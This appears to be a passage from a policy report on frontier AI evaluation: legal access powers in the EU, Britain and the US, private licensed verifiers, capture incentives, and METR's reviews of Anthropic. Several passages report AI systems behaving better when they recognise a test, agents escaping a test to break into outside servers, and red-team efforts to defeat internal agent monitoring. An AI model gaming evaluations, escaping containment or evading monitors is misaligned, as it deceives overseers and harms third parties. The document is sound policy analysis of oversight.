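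The greatest difference may be that an AI model can recognise a test. Gujarat's factories knew their audit dates and could run their pollution controls on the day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced. Unannounced tests work less well on a model, because it can infer from the task itself that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a second team that repeats the test will get the same reassuring result, even if both teams are independent, well paid and honest.

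## Should evaluators have legal powers, and should they be separate from the regulator?

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a legal right to demand access to a model, because a company cannot then withdraw access after a bad report. The EU has such a law, British ministers have proposed one, and American testers still rely on agreements with the companies.

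An evaluator can have the power to inspect a model without the power to order changes to it. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence but cannot make anyone follow its advice, while the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand access to a model and punish its maker. Governments therefore have to decide separately whether evaluators should be able to compel access and whether they should also enforce the rules.

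### How the EU can demand a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the company's documents don't settle the question. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger from one of the most capable models that is large enough to affect the whole EU. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

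The procedure has up to five steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents, such as the results of its own tests.
2. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards.
3. The Commission requests access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It has to give its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.
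4. The office's staff, or outside experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.
5. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

The fine for refusing access can be as high as

the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If refusing access were worth €300 million to that company, the expected fine would exceed the gain once the chance of the maximum fine passed 25 percent. The possibility of losing the European market lowers that threshold.

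The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so the Commission has somebody to send its demands to.

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on new general-purpose models began. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. Four months is too short to learn whether companies will comply promptly, or whether the Commission is willing to fine one that doesn't.

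Article 92 is weakest before a model's release, when the AI Office's power to demand access is doubtful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Findings are most useful before release, and AISI usually gets to test models then, even though it has no legal powers.

### Britain's clause in a cybersecurity bill

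Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (oliritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*), but the party moved slowly in office. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government believed regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For instance, a hospital regulator would look at AI in hospitals, and nobody would regulate the underlying model.

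Pressure grew in September, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By then, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

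Narayan still opposed a dedicated law, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in the same article thought this was overstated, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law doesn't forbid training a model. The argument also has little to do with AISI's problem of getting access to models that companies develop abroad.

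On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology (statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In a press release the same day, the Cabinet Office promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at how companies could report near misses as well as accidents (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

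The bill mainly sets security rules for essential services such as power, water and health, but the new clause would also reach AI companies through those services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the law as a "critical supplier". The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests itself, and impose sanctions if it refused. This could apply even if the energy company had simply downloaded the model.

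Smith opposes the clause, and her account of how broadly it could apply is a critic's reading. Her complaint about process is stronger, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Telecompaper reports that industry consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) will come later. The government is therefore asking Parliament to approve the power before anyone has settled which models it covers, what a company must hand over and how quickly.

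The link to essential services also leaves a gap before a model's release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and a British power company starts using it in June. The developer might count as a critical supplier from June, but in March no essential service depends on the model. Unless the detailed rules cover a developer's future models, AISI would still need the developer's permission to test before release.

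By early December the bill was close to passing. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. The bill would require regulated organisations to send the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a report of any serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller account within 72. Officials could learn from these reports about failures that no test had predicted.

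The government still seeks voluntary cooperation. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said he would pass the bill, but he also "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute and MPs propose

According to MLex's summary of its report, the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release, and intervene after discovering harm. The proposal goes well beyond the government's clause because these powers would apply to a model whether or not a power company or hospital used it.

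In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers had tabled their clause a month earlier, but the MPs still included the lack of statutory access to models. Several other gaps concern what happens around a test:

- Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable, so a tester has no agreed threshold for raising the alarm.
- No independent body has to verify a company's safety claims.
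- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- The government cannot stop or restrict a model's deployment.
- People inside companies who report dangers have too little protection.

Giving an evaluator only a right of access would let it discover that a model was dangerous, but there would still be no agreed definition of "dangerous" and nobody able to stop the release. The committee wanted the government, which is answerable to Parliament, to use research to decide how much risk is acceptable. That is an argument for not giving the decision to AISI, since how much risk the public should bear is a political question that can't be settled by laboratory tests.

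The committee also said that AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies "must be protected and strengthened", so it evidently saw legal powers as an addition to that cooperation. The main dispute is whether AISI can have both.

### American bills

American testers have no legal right to demand access to a model. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model, but only if the developer volunteers.

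Bills to put the federal center into law have mostly aimed to make it permanent. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which Congress did not pass, would have established the original AI Safety Institute in law while keeping its testing voluntary. The June 2026 draft from House Science Committee Republicans also aims to make the center permanent. A permanent center can plan research over several years, but its testers may still depend on companies agreeing to provide models.

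The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join a federal testing program and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment would probably matter more than the fine, since 30 days at the minimum rate comes to $30 million, which is small compared with the revenue from a successful frontier model.

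The senators would put this program in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so has experience with dangerous secrets. The department would then have the legal power, while the center at NIST would still rely on the companies' goodwill.

### Models that stay inside the company

AISI's letter to the prime minister of 29 November raises a problem for any law that applies only from a product's release. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that evidence suggests this is speeding up development, though they were highly uncertain how far it would go. Burnham read these passages to MPs, and Byrne (2026) reproduces them in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. According to The Straits Times, the letter also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would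 work on more powerful systems.

A model that helps build its successor could be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. Neither the EU's definition nor a British clause tied to essential services clearly covers that period. The MPs' committee listed controls on internal deployment and training among the ten gaps it identified.

Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". An embedded tester could see an internal model months before its release and hear what the engineers worry about. But working with those engineers every day would make cultural capture more likely, and if she were there by invitation, the company could ask her to leave.

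In the same exchange, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A legal right to see evidence does not include a right to publish it, so the public could still depend on what a company agrees to disclose.

### When the company is in another country

The committee noted that the most advanced models mostly come from firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". Britain can punish such a firm only through the firm's assets or sales in Britain, and the British market is much smaller than the EU's.

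If Britain demanded access to a company's models, the company could release them there late or not at all. Smith cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so a power to demand access can't explain its 7 percent. The EU's higher figure fits her argument better, although the difference could also come from data protection rules or companies' commercial priorities.

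A conflict with American law would be much harder to solve. The American order of 12 June 2026 that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable covered "any foreign national", including those employed by Anthropic (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*), and AISI's British testers are foreign nationals. If a British law had entitled them to those models that week, Anthropic could have obeyed only one of the two governments. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American government, which could prosecute its executives.

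A University of Surrey paper on the episode recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. Such an agreement would address the obstacle AISI met that September, when the White House asked American companies to hold models back. If a company itself were reluctant, Britain would still need either goodwill or a law. An agreement can also fail when a new president takes office, though openly breaking one does diplomatic damage that a private request to a company does not.

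### Would legal powers destroy goodwill?

AISI grew out of personal contact with AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By August 2026 all three companies were giving AISI models before release, according to TLT's *AI brief August 2026* (2026), though no law required them to.

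Critics of legal powers fear that companies would supply only what the law demanded. Under a voluntary arrangement, an engineer might mention on a call that a model's safeguards behave oddly in Welsh. If the company faced fines, its lawyers would want to join the call, and the engineer would answer only the questions the testers asked. The testers would get access to the model by the legal deadline, but they might not think to test it in Welsh.

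A legal list of what companies must provide also goes out of date. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the leading companies had released models whose written reasoning testers would want to read. Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not a chain of thought or a version of the model with its safeguards off. The phrase "appropriate technical means" may cover these too, but a company could argue about that for months. AISI could ask for them in its next conversation with the company. AISI's Jade Leung told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night.

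Supporters of a law can answer that competition already limits what companies volunteer. A company that gives testers four weeks may lose customers to a rival that gives them three days. If the law requires four weeks from both, neither is put at a disadvantage by being careful. Burnham told MPs he had heard from people in the industry that "intervention is needed", and this may be part of the reason. Some large companies may also like rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, as Stigler would have expected.

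A government with legal powers doesn't have to use them often. The Australian regulators that Ayres and Braithwaite studied seldom used theirs and stayed on cooperative terms with industry, although capture could also explain that. In the EU's structured dialogue, a company can similarly avoid a formal demand by answering questions willingly.

The earlier model of an evaluator's value, which multiplies information, candour and uptake, helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a law reduces information, because companies become guarded, but raises candour, because the evaluator no longer fears losing access. If uptake stays the same, the law does more good than harm as long as the share of information lost is less than

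1 − (candour before / candour after)

With invented figures:

| Candour before the law | Candour after | Information the evaluator can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 11% |

If dependence on companies makes an evaluator hide a lot, a law is worth having even if companies become much less helpful. If the evaluator is already candid, as AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests it sometimes is, a modest loss of informal help could cancel the benefit. The figures leave out any increase in uptake and the chance that a company will end voluntary access. The possibility of losing access strengthens the case for a law.

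A law could preserve some of the informal help by guaranteeing a minimum level of access and leaving the rest to agreement. A company might have to provide the release version, a version without safeguards, and a fixed number of weeks for testing, while discussions with its engineers would stay voluntary and carry no penalties. An evaluator that published a harsh report might then strain its relationship with the company, but it would not risk losing access to the next model.

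### Should the tester also be the regulator?

A company's engineers have more reason to be frank with a scientist who cannot fine their employer. If the scientist works for the regulator, anything the engineers say about a near miss may become evidence in a case against the company. The threat of litigation can also distort the regulator's science. Its testers need results that will hold up in court, so they may prefer an established test with a clear pass mark to a new one that reveals more but is easier to challenge.

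A regulator also acquires a stake in its own decisions. Suppose an agency permits a model's release in May and its testers find a serious flaw in July. The agency can't publish the flaw without admitting its own mistake. A separate investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, doesn't have this conflict because it didn't make the original decision.

The main argument for combining evaluation and regulation is that a regulator with its own testers can act on their findings without waiting for another organisation to read the report, trust it and find the money to respond. Its enforcement staff can also tell the testers what evidence they need before a study begins, which protects well against academic abstraction. Britain also has few people who can test a frontier model, so a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for them or accept AISI's conclusions without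 being able to check them.

Combining the evaluator with the regulator makes the evaluator more valuable to capture. In the earlier example, the evaluator's silence was worth £2 million to the company, rising to £10 million once action on a finding was certain. If 5 percent of the £2 million reaches an evaluator that relies on voluntary access, it gains £100,000 by staying silent. Guaranteed access might cut its share to 2 percent, but 2 percent of £10 million is £200,000. Legal powers can therefore increase the pressure on an evaluator even as they remove a company's favourite way of applying it. The remedy is to strengthen the deterrents against hiding a finding whenever the evaluator's powers increase.

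Some arrangements fall between full separation and a single agency. In the EU, independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk and outside experts can carry out its tests, but the Commission chooses the experts and makes the decision. Liu's proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would bring federally funded research centers into the American cyber framework but leave the final decision with security agencies. She models it on FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take more time and money, which is a real drawback when the whole testing period is 30 days.

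| Arrangement | Closest example | Failure it guards against | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, no regulator for frontier models | Britain's AISI today | Minimum compliance and guarded engineers | Capture through access, and findings nobody has to act on |
| Statutory access, separate regulator | The US transport safety board and the aviation regulator | Capture through access, and a regulator judging its own decisions | Findings that the regulator ignores or cannot understand |
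| Statutory access, tester inside the regulator | The EU AI Office | Academic abstraction | Defensive companies, legalistic testing and a more valuable target for capture |

A separate evaluator with statutory access looks like the best starting point for Britain, because AISI already has the scientific staff and mainly lacks secure access to models and a body obliged to respond to its findings. The arrangement would work only if such a body existed. The evaluator would also need a way to pass serious findings to the regulator. Companies will stop talking to the evaluator if everything they say goes straight to enforcement staff, but without any reporting the regulator may learn of a danger only when the public does. A workable rule might protect what engineers say in discussion but require the evaluator to pass on any test result above an agreed level of danger.

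The government's clause would not create this arrangement. According to Smith, the government would hold the powers both to inspect AI companies and to punish them, and AISI's staff already work for ministers. A minister could then order a test, see the result first, and decide whether to use it against a company whose investment she hoped to attract.

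## Would licensed private evaluators do better?

A government could license private organisations to test AI, giving up some of its own control over testing. They could pay staff more than a civil service does and would have less to fear from a minister, but under most proposals their income would come from the companies they check.

### How a regulatory market works

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments create a market for regulation. The government sets the outcome companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for delivery drones. Private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, compete to sell companies the rules and checks to achieve it, and every company must buy from one of them. The government regulates the private regulators. This differs from self-regulation because the companies don't choose the outcome.

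The main argument for the scheme is that government lacks the money and talent to keep up with AI. Clark and Hadfield point out that in 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. A profitable market might attract some of that talent to regulation. Both had posts at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so the idea came from people close to the industry it would regulate. But they also discuss capture and cite credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings.

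Everyone in this market has a reason to do the job well and a reason to do it badly:

| Step | Where the money comes from | Reason to do it well | Reason to do it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets the outcome | Taxpayers | Voters will blame it for a disaster | A vague target offends nobody |
| Company hires a private regulator | The company's own budget | A good regulator may prevent a costly accident | A lenient one is cheaper and causes no delays |
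| Private regulator checks the company | The company's fee | Better methods may win customers | Thorough tests cost money and may lose the customer |
| Government checks the private regulator | Taxpayers or licence fees | It can compare several regulators | Closing one down leaves its customers unchecked |

The government can find out which private drone regulators are failing by counting accidents. The frontier AI disasters it most wants to prevent have not happened, so it has to judge private AI evaluators by their methods instead. To do that, it still needs some of the expertise it hoped to buy from them.

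### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees.

The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to check companies' safety measures. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would check the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk and how well the developer carries it out. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The checks would include models used only by the company's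 own staff, which neither the EU's law nor the British clause clearly covers.

An organisation that wants a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests for approval. Once hired, it could see unredacted records and systems and speak to staff. The process would then run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
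2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to say whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department its response and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can order the company to stop using or developing the model.

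This process protects well against academic abstraction because somebody has to respond to every report by a deadline. Sending the report to both recipients at once also gives the company less opportunity to negotiate over a finding before officials see it.

The IVO applies a much weaker standard. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. An IVO that put the chance at 12 percent would fail it. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 12, so a lenient IVO could pass almost any model without writing anything provably false.

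Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Some in the industry have been less enthusiastic. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

### A clearinghouse or an industry body

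Under the FRONTIER Act, the company picks its own IVO. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would choose each company's auditor instead. It would also accredit the auditors and collect fees from AI companies. Garcia and Singh, who wrote the proposal, complain that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they selected. That overlooks AISI and its American counterpart, although companies decide whether to give those bodies access.

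The fee scheme's main weakness is that it is "opt-in". A company can't dismiss its auditor, but if it can leave the scheme after a harsh report, it keeps much of the power that dismissal would give it. Customers or insurers might deter companies from leaving by insisting on an audit from the clearinghouse, though a law could do so more reliably.

Discussion of the White House's Super Intelligence Force has raised another possibility, a self-regulatory organisation that AI companies would run. Clark and Hadfield cite FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as an example of a private membership body with authority delegated by government. An AI version could start without waiting for Congress, and its staff would know the technology. Each company would also want its rivals to obey the rules.

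But the companies would all benefit from rules that none found burdensome. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can discipline one without risking its own survival. An AI body might have five or six, and if one left, the body would lose a large share of its budget. Self-regulation also lacks formal political accountability, as Clark and Hadfield note, and companies often adopt it to ward off government rules.

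| | FRONTIER Act | Federal clearinghouse | Industry-run body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as safe enough | Congress and the Commerce Department | The clearinghouse sets standards for auditors | The member companies |
| Who chooses the checker | The company | The clearinghouse | The industry body |
| Who pays | The company | Companies that join, through pooled fees | The members |
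| A company's easiest way out | Hire a more lenient IVO | Don't join | Persuade other members to relax the rules |

### Shopping for a lenient checker

The main objection to private evaluators is that companies will hire the ones that find the fewest problems, as bond issuers may have done with credit rating agencies. Supporters reply that an evaluator won't want to risk losing its licence. How strongly that risk deters lenient evaluations depends on how many clients the evaluator has.

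Let V be the profit an evaluator expects from keeping a client, and p the extra chance of losing that client after a strict report. Let n be the number of similar clients it has, and d the chance that the government discovers its leniency and takes away its licence. Leniency pays when

p × V > d × n × V, so d < p / n

If a strict report raises the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points, an evaluator with only that client gains from leniency unless leniency carries at least a 40 percent chance of losing its licence. For an evaluator with four clients, a 10 percent chance is enough to deter leniency, because losing the licence means losing all four.

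This is a problem for frontier AI, which has only a handful of potential clients. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". But if ten organisations compete to check six companies, most will have one client or none, and so little business to lose if their licences are revoked. If only two share the work, each has a lot to lose, but the government can hardly revoke one's licence without leaving half the industry unchecked.

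Having a central body assign evaluators tackles the problem more directly. An evaluator who reports bad results then has almost no risk of losing the company's business, as long as the company can't leave the scheme. Repeat checks make false reports more likely to be caught. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were subject to both measures, and false reports fell sharply.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't centrally assign IVOs to companies, and its section on verification doesn't stop a company from replacing its IVO. It does let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to check a finding. But unlike in Gujarat, these checks would not be routine, and the bill doesn't require a different organisation to do the second assessment.

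The bill also bans companies from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but the ban covers only a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan. The bill leaves conflicts of interest at IVOs, whose judgments matter more, to regulations that officials have yet to write, though those officials could easily extend the ban to IVOs.

### Paying for vigilance

Even an evaluator that nobody pressures may skimp on testing, because good methods are expensive. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could prevent this. In its model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. AI companies see that choice and decide whether to be careful. Some are always careful, some never are, and some are careful only when the regulator is good enough to catch them.

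Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the government instead paid a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a good regulator would frighten companies into behaving safely, catch nobody and earn no bounties. It would then have a reason to cut its spending, after which companies could be careless again.

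The table uses invented figures to apply their argument to a company that is careful only when its regulator is thorough. Thorough testing costs $10 million, the government pays $30 million, and a careless regulator spends nothing and finds nothing.

| Payment scheme | Thorough regulator earns | Careless regulator earns | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | $20m | $30m | Carelessness |
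| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −$10m | $0 | Carelessness |
| Vigilant, and the government discovers 80% of missed dangers | $20m | $6m | Thoroughness |
| Vigilant, and the government discovers 20% of missed dangers | $20m | $24m | Carelessness |

The last row shows why Bova and colleagues insist that the government must keep its own capacity to monitor AI. If the government can't tell when a private regulator has missed something, vigilant incentives become close to a flat payment. A body like AISI would therefore still be needed in a regulatory market, to test a sample of the same models and catch what private evaluators missed.

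Bova and colleagues also found that a regulatory market balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But their model is rather favorable to private regulators. It matches 50 of them with 50 AI companies, so a company can take advantage of a careless regulator but can't seek one out.

The FRONTIER Act contains something like a vigilant incentive. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. An IVO can also lose its licence for using methods that new technology has made obsolete.

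The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, an organisation might refuse the work at any price because it could have to pay for a catastrophe. But the protection makes the licensing office almost the only body that can punish a careless IVO.

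### Does capture move to the licensing office?

A company that couldn't influence its evaluator could try to influence whoever grants the licences. Approving one lenient evaluator, or rejecting the methods of a strict one, could help every company in the industry. These decisions would also attract less attention than a verdict on a famous model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary appoints the licensing official, an under secretary. The Commerce Department also houses the government's own testing center, which serves as industry's main contact in government and lost two directors in four months. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies and models the law covers, but not lower them. Lobbying could therefore get a company removed from the law's coverage, but even if evidence showed that smaller models had become dangerous, only a new act of Congress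 could extend the law to their developers.

The bill does let several outsiders see what happens. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue companies that break the rules. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. A company would find it harder to win over all of them than a single agency. Journalists would see less, because the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests.

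The clearinghouse would have even more power than the licensing office, since it would also assign the auditors. Garcia and Singh favor private auditors partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. The same decisions could expose the clearinghouse too. Random assignment would help because an official couldn't pick a lenient auditor, though she could still decide which auditors enter the draw.

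Companies can also influence the law before there is an office to capture. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and Anthropic knows a good deal about the subject. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a draft isn't capture unless Congress adopts it against the public interest.

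### What METR can do without a licence

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the closest existing thing to an IVO, though it has no licence or legal powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not meant to claim it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. METR has since grown a great deal, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the yearly budget of the American government's center.

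Its work on Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of voluntary private evaluation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material left out of the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples found only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded from the public one.

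Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing, and that its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic, but a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a report has a reason to be careful from the first draft.

METR then got much deeper access. As Kanehiro Akinai reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, with no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The results appeared in November:

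| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Risk was probably low, but the report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

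Deeper access therefore gave METR more evidence, but the public saw a smaller share of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and a government evaluator might have agreed to it. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It was also free to contradict the company. The finding about the early warning threshold appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

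Outside review can help even before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. While gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

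Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end METR's access at will, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if the independence rules for financial auditors applied.

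The criticism of METR's authority is right, and a licence with a legal right of access would largely answer it. The social ties are harder to deal with. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to show its independence from the industry. That requirement could exclude many of the people best able to do the job if read strictly, or allow cultural capture if read loosely.

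### OpenAI's dismissals

An evaluator also depends on what a company's employees feel able to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

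The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the researchers. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

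Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

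Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair. Some cooperation between OpenAI and METR continued. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attempt, with the research group Redwood Research, to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. The two groups had found several new weaknesses.

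Still, an OpenAI engineer who gets a question from METR now has a reason to ask a lawyer before answering. The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat by giving an IVO a right to speak to staff, so an employee in Korbak's position could show that the law authorised the conversation. The company could still impose confidentiality rules, and the company and the employee could disagree about whether the employee had followed them. The right also wouldn't cover work like Balesni's with other companies, because those companies are not his employer's licensed evaluator.

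## Which working rules keep an evaluator candid and useful?

An evaluation body can adopt many safeguards without a new law. AISI could publish the terms on which companies give it models, and CAISI could announce the dates of its reports in advance, if their ministers agreed. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes time or staff or makes companies less willing to talk.

### Choosing the EU's scientific panel

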